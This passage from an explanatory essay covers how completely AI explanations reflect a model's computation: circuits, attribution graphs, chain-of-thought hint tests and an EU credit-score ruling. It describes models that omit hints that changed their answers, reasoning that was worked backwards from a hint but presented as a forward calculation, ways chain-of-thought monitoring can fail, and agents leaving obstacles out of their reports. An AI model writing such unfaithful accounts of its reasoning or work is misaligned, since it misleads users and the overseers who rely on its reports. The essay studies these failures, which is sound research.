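*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) partly addresses the problem of backups by looking for heads whose role emerges only after others have been removed. Adding the top eight heads it found to an incomplete version of the GPT-2 circuit reduced the incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Both figures come from removing one set of heads, the main ones, so they aren't comparable with the 3.09 that Wang and colleagues found by searching for the worst case.

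More recent work has found that a circuit can outperform the model it comes from. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin by which the model favoured the right answer. When the researchers added another 110 heads, the circuit did better than the intact model, because many of the heads still left out reduce the preference for the right answer. An explanation that omits those heads would make the model seem more confident than it is. Wang and colleagues' formula measures the size of the gap between circuit and model in either direction, so exceeding the model doesn't improve a circuit's score.

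*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* also uses a second sense of completeness, which is whether the chosen heads still perform the task on prompts that weren't used to choose them. This resembles Sokol and Flach's idea that a complete explanation holds beyond a single case.

### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues traced one circuit by hand for one type of sentence. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed a method that can draw a diagram for any single prompt. These diagrams, called attribution graphs, are made of "features", which here means patterns inside the model, such as one that is active when the text concerns Texas, rather than inputs such as income.

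The method has four main steps:

1. **Train a replacement for the MLPs.** Individual neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers train a second network to imitate the MLPs' outputs using millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These are often easier to interpret.
2. **Correct its errors.** The replacement is imperfect. In a small research model, it produced the same most likely next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. For the prompt under study, the researchers therefore add back whatever the replacement missed. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine the positions each head reads from. The output now matches exactly.
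3. **Draw the graph.** Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another.
4. **Prune it.** An algorithm removes the nodes and edges that have the least influence on the output.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, then to features that promote the answer "Austin". In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) checked this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California, after which the model answered "Sacramento".

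The contributions to each feature add up exactly, much as feature attributions do under the completeness axiom. In both cases, an exact sum is not evidence that the explanation is good. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* makes this point about its own exact decomposition, which it calls an accounting identity.

### How unexplained error enters the score

The error nodes make the total come out right, but nobody can interpret them. They have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one simply stops. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on them:

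- The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or words instead of errors. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt without meeting an error.

Suppose "Austin" gets 80% of its input from a Texas feature and 20% from an error. The Texas feature gets 75% of its input from the word "Dallas" and 25% from another error. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score gives "Austin" a weight of 1 and the Texas feature a weight of 0.8, its share of the influence on the answer, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) ÷ 1.8, or about 0.78.

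The completeness score gives partial credit for each step, while the replacement score falls with every error. On one representative prompt, the method scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. An older type of replacement network, which needs longer chains of features, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The completeness scores are almost equal, but the older network leaves far more of the output untraceable.

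### What the score doesn't count as missing

Sometimes the errors make it clear that a graph is incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for malware in a request written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

Other omissions don't affect the score. An attribution graph explains much of what the MLPs do, but it takes the attention patterns as given. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature that was active on the text after "(B)". It didn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the right year, which is the part worth explaining. Wang and colleagues also left out part of the model, since they explained attention heads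 but not the MLPs. In both cases, "complete" applies only to the parts that the researchers set out to explain.

The score also counts a feature as explained even if nobody knows what it represents. People label features by looking at texts that activate them, and Ameisen and colleagues say these labels are typically much too coarse. For addition, where they could check every possible input, they found they had mislabelled several features. One feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

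Finally, the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original in a different way. To test this, the researchers switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the graph's predictions. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. In a separate test, they made the same changes to both networks, and the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. A graph could therefore have a completeness score near 1 and still be partly unsound.

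### Pruning costs completeness

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The default pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers completeness by about 20%. Pruned nodes count as errors, so the completeness score shows what each cut costs. For a prompt that asks the model to finish an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report four versions of the same graph:

| Nodes left | Completeness score |
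| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The first cut in the table removes 99 nodes and lowers the fidelity score by 0.04. The last removes 28 nodes and lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. Gilpin and colleagues wanted researchers to report this kind of trade-off curve. The score measures fidelity, but the number of nodes is only a rough stand-in for readability, and nobody has shown that people understand a graph of 55 nodes better than one of 137. Ameisen and colleagues chose the default by hand and call it arbitrary.

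Even 55 nodes are too many for most readers, so the researchers usually group similar features by hand and draw a simple diagram of the most interesting ones. They deliberately don't score these diagrams. A diagram about addition might leave out the features that identify the prompt as a maths problem, which are necessary for the answer but uninteresting. Miller would probably approve of leaving them out, since few people who ask how a model adds two numbers want to know how it recognised a sum. However, the published scores apply to something larger than the diagram most people look at.

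*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) closes some of this gap. It applies both scores to the small grouped graph and counts only influence that passes through the grouped features, so anything the grouping leaves out lowers the scores.

### Are the graphs useful to researchers?

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and that even in the successful cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure is unusually frank, but it is a subjective rating of usefulness by the people who built the tool, and they say it is difficult to quantify precisely. It suggests that a graph can cover most of the influence on an output without giving an expert any interesting insight. A natural next step would be to check whether the satisfying graphs were the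 ones with high scores.

Since Anthropic released its tools in 2025, other researchers have achieved high coverage on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on software for training the replacement networks, reports completeness scores of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. These scores mean that little of the influence in the graphs comes from errors, but they don't measure whether the graphs help anyone.

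Of the 2026 studies, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson) comes closest to testing both fidelity and usefulness. A standard attribution graph has separate nodes for every word or word fragment, so it becomes unmanageable in a long conversation. Der and colleagues average the model's activations over each turn and look for features in the averages. They estimate that a ten-turn conversation of 250 word fragments then needs about 5,000 candidate nodes instead of 128,000.

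A language model judged how well averaged features and word-level features described a turn. It found the averaged features' description more complete in 88% of their comparisons. But when it had to pick out the right text from ten candidates, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the best version of the word-level ones. The averaged features covered topic, style and tone, while the word-level features included the odd details that make a text recognisable. Which set is more complete depends on whether the reader wants to characterise a text or identify it.

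Der and colleagues then used the graphs to investigate a conversation in which a model first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The averaged graph traced the nonsense to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to earlier turns about nuclear weapons. The word-level graph led to features for chemical names and a data format, which did not explain the model's behavior. The example illustrates well how a readable graph can help, but it is one conversation, and the researchers judged the result themselves. The averaged graphs were also somewhat worse at predicting what happened when the researchers altered a feature, so the gain in readability came with some loss of fidelity.

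The time and money an explanation takes matter to researchers as well. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate that labelling and grouping the features in one graph takes one to two hours. Patel and colleagues had a language model do it for between 5 and 60 cents. When a second language model used descriptions of the groups to pick out texts that activate their features, it did about as well with the first model's groups as with human ones. Patel and colleagues then produced graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model choose the ten most promising, and found two of the ten interesting. Nobody checked the other 990, so the experiment can't show how many useful graphs the language model missed.

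Attempts to use graphs on real failures have had mixed results. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined cases where models got benchmark questions wrong. It found some regularities in the graphs, such as which layers mattered most. But the graphs' structure didn't separate the failures into clear types, so anyone diagnosing a fault would still have to read the graphs one at a time.

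The most direct measure of usefulness so far is based on simulatability. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups a model's neurons automatically and has a language model describe each group. A second language model uses only the description to predict which words activate the group and how the group affects the output. On questions about state capitals, human and automatic descriptions were equally good for predicting what activates a group, with an average correlation of about 0.78 between predicted and actual values. For effects on the output, the correlation was 0.65 with the human descriptions and 0.81 with the automatic ones.

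The comparison covers only eight groups, and it favours the automatic descriptions because the method writes several for each group and keeps the best-scoring one. It still suggests that a label can look right to a researcher but omit much of what a part does. The reader in this test was also a language model, and Poché and colleagues found that such simulated users can be a poor guide to what an explanation conveys. In an equivalent test with people, researchers would predict, with and without the graph, what happens when someone switches off part of a model. There seems to be no such published experiment on attribution graphs.

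## Reasoning text that leaves out what changed the answer

Switching off parts of a network requires access to it, and most people who use a language model see only the text it produces. Many models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. It reads like an explanation, and many researchers treat it as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had a language model classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. About 22% relied on the text as an account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

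Researchers can test whether a chain of thought leaves out an influence on a language model's answer by adding an influence themselves and checking whether the text mentions it. They can't check in general whether the text is complete, because nobody can list everything that influenced the answer.

### The hint test

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
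2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint very probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint or, in stricter versions, gives it as a reason.

The result is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. In effect, it measures model-centred completeness for one factor that researchers know is important.

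Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern, and when it led to a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

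In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time. Developers trained both models to write long chains of thought, so a lack of training in written reasoning doesn't explain the omissions.

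### How often newer models mention the hint

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The five text-based kinds of hint produced 10,276 switched answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

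These figures look much better than those of 2025, but part of the difference comes from the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that the model may have changed, and also points to a broader definition of acknowledgement and more explicit hints, including a new one that was an instruction to use the leaked answer.

What counts as a mention also matters a lot. Young scored the same texts again with a program that searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and used a panel of three other models only if it found none.

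| Hint | Judge: the text relies on the hint | Phrase search, then panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Almost every text that followed the professor mentioned the professor, according to the second method, but only about half treated the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, according to the first. A text that notes the opinion and then argues for C on other grounds hints at what caused the answer but doesn't state it.

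The lowest figure in the table may also be too low. The sixth hint, which only reordered the options, was followed by just 186 switches to the target answer. If most of those were ordinary variation between runs, a similar number of the 650 switches in the first row could be too, and we shouldn't expect the reasoning text to mention a hint that had no effect.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) reports a similarly wide gap between two smaller models. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B's reasoning text mentioned the hint's influence in 89.4% of the cases where its answer switched, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

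*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower rate, but it isn't comparable with the others because it counts every trial, including those where the model ignored the hint. Mehta tested 11 leading models in December 2025, and they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, with rates of 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, a tag in the question gave a wrong meaning for "GDP", and the model answered "gross domestic product" without mentioning the tag. That trial lowers the reported rate even though the tag hadn't changed the answer.

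Mehta's study is more informative about the downside of demanding completeness. In a follow-up experiment, models instructed to look for hints and report them answered 27.7% of questions correctly, compared with 43.6% without the instructions. They also followed the misleading hint more often (53.2% compared with 29.5%). The two sets of questions weren't matched, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

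Mehta also reports that, with these instructions, models reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. That figure is doubtful because it came from a keyword search that included the word "hint", so a reply such as "I see no hints here" would have counted as a false report.

### Is the text incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A language model does many calculations at once, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of words, so the text has to leave things out. It can omit the hint and still truthfully describe part of the reasoning.

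Barez and colleagues define faithfulness in a way that largely removes this distinction. They set four conditions: each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be correct by the standards of the subject. A text needn't describe every calculation, but one that omits a hint that reversed the answer is unfaithful by definition, because the hint is clearly a critical cause. They accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

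The disagreement is therefore partly about what "fidelity" means. If fidelity consists of soundness and completeness, a failed hint test shows that the text is incomplete. It leaves open the factual question of soundness, which is whether the reasons in the text are true.

Sometimes the stated reasons aren't true. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote out a calculation that arrived at 4. Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's internal parts and found that it had worked backwards from the hint to produce the intermediate value it needed, 0.8. The text presented this as a forward calculation, so it was unsound as well as incomplete. The hint test gives the same result for this text as for one whose reasons are true but partial.

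### Other tests of the same texts

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models and multi-step questions. They used three hints: a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata, and black squares that marked the right answer in the worked examples and the suggested answer in the question. At least 80% of the texts failed the hint test for every combination of model, hint and question set. Nearly all failed when the hint was the metadata or the black squares.

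They then gave the texts that had failed two other tests:

- **Filler:** Replace the whole chain of thought with "..." and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the text passes. More than 20% passed in many settings, and 60% in the best one.
- **Unlearning:** Retrain the model to forget one step of the reasoning at a time. The text passes if forgetting any of the steps changes the answer. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the texts passed in every setting. Google's small Gemma model did worse on this test, though better on the first.

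In two larger models, up to 72% of the failed texts passed the filler test with black squares, but in one of those models almost none passed with metadata.

These results show that many texts affected the answer even though they omitted the hint, but not that the texts gave the real reasons for the answer. The unlearning test is also easy to pass, since a text needs only one influential step.

A related measure removes one reasoning step at a time and records how much the probability of the answer changes, treating a bigger change as a sign of greater faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared this measure with human judgement on about 630 chains of thought that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Given one of each, the measure ranked the faithful one higher only about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

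Angdembay and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so removing the step changes little. An excuse written to fit the answer may stop making sense without that step. People who label texts can't see inside the model either, but the same reversal appeared in texts where a planted hint had changed the answer. Passing this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a text is faithful.

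### Does the hint work through the text?

A hint can change the answer in two ways. It can act directly, so that the model ignores its own reasoning, or it can change the reasoning, which then leads to a different answer. Zaman and Srivastava separate the two with mediation analysis, a statistical method that mixes questions and texts from different runs. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the hinted answer:

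| Question | Chain of thought | Probability of hinted answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 25% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 40% |

Changing only the question gives the direct effect, 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points. Changing only the text gives the indirect effect, 40 − 10 = 30 points.

In the three small models, texts that never mentioned the professor still had a clear indirect effect in every setting. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. But in Qwen-3-32B, one of the two larger models, the text made the hinted answer slightly less likely with metadata, so the hint must have worked some other way.

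Zaman and Srivastava conclude that these texts aren't merely excuses made up after the decision, which is right in the sense that the text helps to produce the answer. But an excuse can have an indirect effect too, because a text that argues for C will push the model towards C whether or not its argument is the real reason. Some of the texts also stated the answer outright.

For example, suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans, and a note in an applicant's file says that a bank employee would refuse her. The model writes a paragraph about her missed payments and refuses the loan. Without the note, it would have written about her steady income and approved the loan. The paragraph did lead to the refusal, and everything in it may be true, but she wouldn't learn from it that the employee's opinion changed the decision.

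A formal definition of completeness from Jia and colleagues has the same gap. They call a chain of thought complete if someone who has read it would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt:

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Here P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer. The left side is the information that P adds about A once C is known. Jia and colleagues treat completeness as separate from sufficiency (the text is enough to predict the answer) and necessity (changing the text changes the answer). If the hint changes the answer without changing the text, a reader of the text expects one answer and the model gives another, so the text is incomplete. But if the hint steers the text towards the hinted answer, the text alone is enough to predict that answer, so it is complete by this definition even though it fails the hint test.

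The definition suits someone who wants to predict the answer from the text, but not someone who wants to know why the model argued for one answer over another. Jia and colleagues also trained small models with methods that weaken the direct route from prompt to answer, and found that the models' use of shortcuts became more visible in their reasoning.

### Sixteen chances to mention the hint

Zaman and Srivastava's last argument concerns repeated sampling. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce many different chains of thought. If a model leaves out the hint only because each text is selective, some of its other texts should mention it. The measure they propose, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k texts does:

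faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled texts whose answer switched to the hinted one, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose the answer switched in 20 texts, and two of them mention the hint. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 texts, and 8,568 of these contain no text that mentions the hint. So faithful@5 is 1 − 8,568 ÷ 15,504, or about 0.45. For a single text, it is 0.10.

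The researchers generated 128 texts for each question. With the professor's hint, the Gemma model's score came close to 0.9 for 16 texts, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra texts hardly changed the small models' scores. Qwen-3-32B improved with all three hints, most with the professor's.

They read the rise as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But faithful@k cannot fall as k grows, and it rises whenever at least one text mentions the hint and at least one doesn't. If the rate were the same for every question, a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its texts would reach 0.9 with 16 texts. The difference between hints doesn't settle the question either, because a low starting rate is enough to explain the nearly flat line for metadata. If only one text in 200 mentions the metadata,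 the score for 16 texts is still just 0.08.

The judge was also unreliable. When Zaman and Srivastava checked its decisions by hand, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. With its overall agreement of 80%, these figures imply that it reported a mention in about one in ten texts that had none. At that rate, it would report at least one false mention in a set of 16 such texts about 83% of the time. It must have made this mistake less often with metadata and black squares, where the scores stayed low, but it may have inflated the 0.9 for the professor's hint. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated their filler and unlearning tests on texts without any of the hint's words, but that check doesn't cover faithful@k.

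They also suggest that tight length limits cause much of the omission, but other evidence points against this. Chen and colleagues found that texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Young allowed up to 16,384 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning and found no consistent relationship between the typical length of a model's reasoning and how often it acknowledged the hint.

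Even if the objection is right about the cause, it doesn't help an ordinary user much, who reads only one text. A mention of the note doesn't help the applicant if it appears in a paragraph the bank never sent her. An auditor, however, could use repeated sampling, since it takes little effort and a suspicious factor that appears in just one of 16 texts is worth testing.

### Hints that take some working out

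Most hints in these studies reveal the answer directly, so a model can follow them without writing anything down. Researchers can make this harder by using hints that require a calculation to get the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested 11 models with such hints, including some that the models could have solved without writing out the steps. The models tended to write out their use of the hint even when they didn't need to, unless they were told to hide it.

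This is encouraging for people who read chains of thought to catch bad behaviour, because a complicated scheme also takes some working out. But a model's need for the text doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) states. A model also needs no calculation to follow many influences that worry auditors, such as an applicant's age or a colleague's opinion.

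### The answer leaves out more than the reasoning

Many users never see the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used the data from the 12 models to compare the reasoning with the answer that a user would read. Across 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, words related to the hint appeared in:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
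| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In the 819 cases where OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint, the words appeared in 93% of its reasoning texts but never in its answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, the words appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

The keywords included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in a text that doesn't refer to the hint. Long reasoning texts are more likely to contain them by chance, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks. But chance matches can't explain why some models almost never mentioned the hint in their answers while others usually did. A developer who checks only the reasoning may therefore overestimate how much the user learns.

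### Predicting a model from its own explanations

An explanation that leaves things out can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers help an observer predict what the model will do next, a property called simulatability. They studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5.

Each model made yes-or-no judgements about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and explained each judgement. An observer saw the case and the judgement, then predicted the model's judgement on a second real case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results of five observers, all of them language models.

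The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Explanations improved observers' accuracy for every model, and the conclusion held when the researchers used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

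Mayne and colleagues also had other models explain the same judgements. These explanations helped less than the model's own, even when the other model was stronger. This is the study's best evidence for fidelity, because an explanation that was merely sensible should have helped just as much no matter which model wrote it. It suggests models' own explanations contain some information about how those particular models decide.

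Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that its principle is not to intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The explanation had left out gender, much as the misleading bail rules did.

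Cases like this don't seem to reflect a general pattern of hiding sensitive features. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when education changed, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference.

No people took part in Mayne and colleagues' study, and Poché and colleagues found that simulated users can score well without using an explanation. Mayne and colleagues address much of this problem by comparing results with and without explanations, but the comparison doesn't show that a human reader would gain as much.

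### Judging whether the answer is right

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati recruited high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

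There were five groups of 25 participants. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one addition: the full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote these arguments afterwards. "False trust" is the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Rated helpful |
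| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | Not asked |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

The table doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments increase false trust. The group without any explanation had the highest false trust, which the researchers attribute to how little information it had. People who saw the chain of thought accepted more right answers than that group and about as many wrong ones. Each group accepted only about 120 answers, so the margin of error for false trust is around nine points, which is larger than any difference between the groups.

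A safer reading is that most of the explanations did little to help people catch mistakes. People accepted nearly half of the wrong answers even with the most promising format, which gave arguments on both sides.

Participants were asked to rate whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the lowest ratings to the chain of thought, the only text in the study that the model had produced on its way to the answer. They gave the highest to the one-sided argument, whose author had no part in solving the problem. Ratings are generally a poor guide to fidelity, and in this study their order was nearly the reverse of what one would expect.

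People who found a chain of thought helpful judged the answer less accurately. They accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 43.9% of those were wrong. People who didn't find it helpful accepted 35.6%, and 35.5% of those were wrong. Summaries showed the same pattern (44.4% compared with 38.9%), but the two kinds of argument showed the reverse, so the study doesn't show that helpful explanations raise false trust in general. Participants also rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a text helpful because they had already decided to believe it.

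### Why both results can hold

Mayne and colleagues' observers had to predict the model's behavior, while Palod and colleagues' participants had to decide whether the model was right. An explanation can help with the first task and not the second. If the explanation from a bank's model is that it refuses everyone with three loans, an applicant can predict its decision for anyone with three loans, but she doesn't learn whether those people are really more likely to default.

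An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a doctor may benefit from a textbook argument for a diagnosis, even if the model actually copied the diagnosis from a similar case. The doctor can check the argument against her own knowledge. If she can't, she can judge it only by its tone, as most participants in the exam study had to. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities that each need their own test.

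The two studies also used different material. A table of patients has only a few features, so an explanation that names the important ones reveals much of the model's rule. A solution to an exam problem may have dozens of steps, and one mistake is enough to make the answer wrong. The readers differed too. The exam study used only humans, who tire and skim, while the prediction study used only language models.

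### Listing every factor the task needs

The hint test checks for one planted factor. Meek and colleagues proposed a broader check in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (2025). They use "verbosity" to mean whether the text lists every factor needed to solve the task, not how long it is. According to Young's summary of their results, a model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits key factors, and models from different developers differ sharply in this.

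Verbosity is closer than the hint test to the ordinary idea of a complete explanation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* points out that nobody can yet identify the key influences from a model's computation, or even say exactly which influences count as key. Verbosity avoids this difficulty by taking the list of influences from the task.

But the factors a task requires aren't always the ones a model used. Assessing the refused applicant requires her income, loans and missed payments. A chain of thought that discusses all three would get the highest verbosity score, even if her age had also contributed to the refusal or her income had played no part in it. The hint test can detect the omission of a real influence, but only one that the researchers planted. An auditor would want both tests, and would also want to change her age and run the model again.

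### When an agent doesn't mention what went wrong

Language models increasingly work as agents that carry out a task over many steps and then report back. The user often relies on the report to learn what the agent did, so an omission can matter even if every sentence is true. Suppose an agent assessing a batch of loan applications can't open one applicant's payment record. If it gives a verdict on her without mentioning this, the bank would trust the verdict more than it should.

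Instructions to report such obstacles might work better than the instructions in Mehta's experiment did, because they would ask for something easier. A model can report a missing file by repeating what happened during the task, but to report a hint's influence it has to describe the causes of its own answer. The user can also check a report of an obstacle against the log of what the agent did.

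## A court decides how much of a credit score must be explained

The user of an AI agent can check its report against a log, but someone refused credit usually has only what the company tells her. European Union law sets a minimum for what the company must tell her. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman it calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet, which sells such assessments.

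The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In CK's case, the Court had to decide how complete that information must be.

### What CK was told and what an expert wanted

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic to her. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more. It had given her a score and said certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian federal court found that this information didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new.

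The explanation also seemed wrong. The information CK received showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had led the operator to doubt that she could pay €10 a month.

CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to decide exactly what Dun & Bradstreet must disclose. It appointed an expert, who listed a minimum:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
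- the mathematical formula
- the value the company assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data count the same, such as a band of ages

This is close to Markus and colleagues' definition of completeness, since it should be enough to reproduce the score. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation.

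The toy credit model shows why one person's score isn't enough to check an explanation. Its real formula is 4 + income − 2 × open loans − missed payments, which gives the refused applicant −1. Suppose the bank sent her a false formula, 2 − open loans. That also gives −1, so she couldn't tell from her own score that it was false. Someone with the same income and missed payments but only one open loan would score 3 with the real formula and 1 with the false one. But checking the formula this way uses another customer's data, which the GDPR also protects.

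The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what makes information "meaningful", whether the person must be able to check that the decision was based on it, and what to do if checking would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The Vienna court considered a right to this information "meaningless and useless" without any means of checking, because companies could give false information.

### An explanation good enough to contest the decision

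The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", whose sense differs between the official languages. The word used means "useful" in the Dutch version, "relevant" in the Romanian and "significant" in the Spanish, while the English and German words can also mean "intelligible". The Court decided that all these meanings apply together. The right therefore covers all relevant information about how a company used someone's data, but the company must present it concisely and intelligibly.

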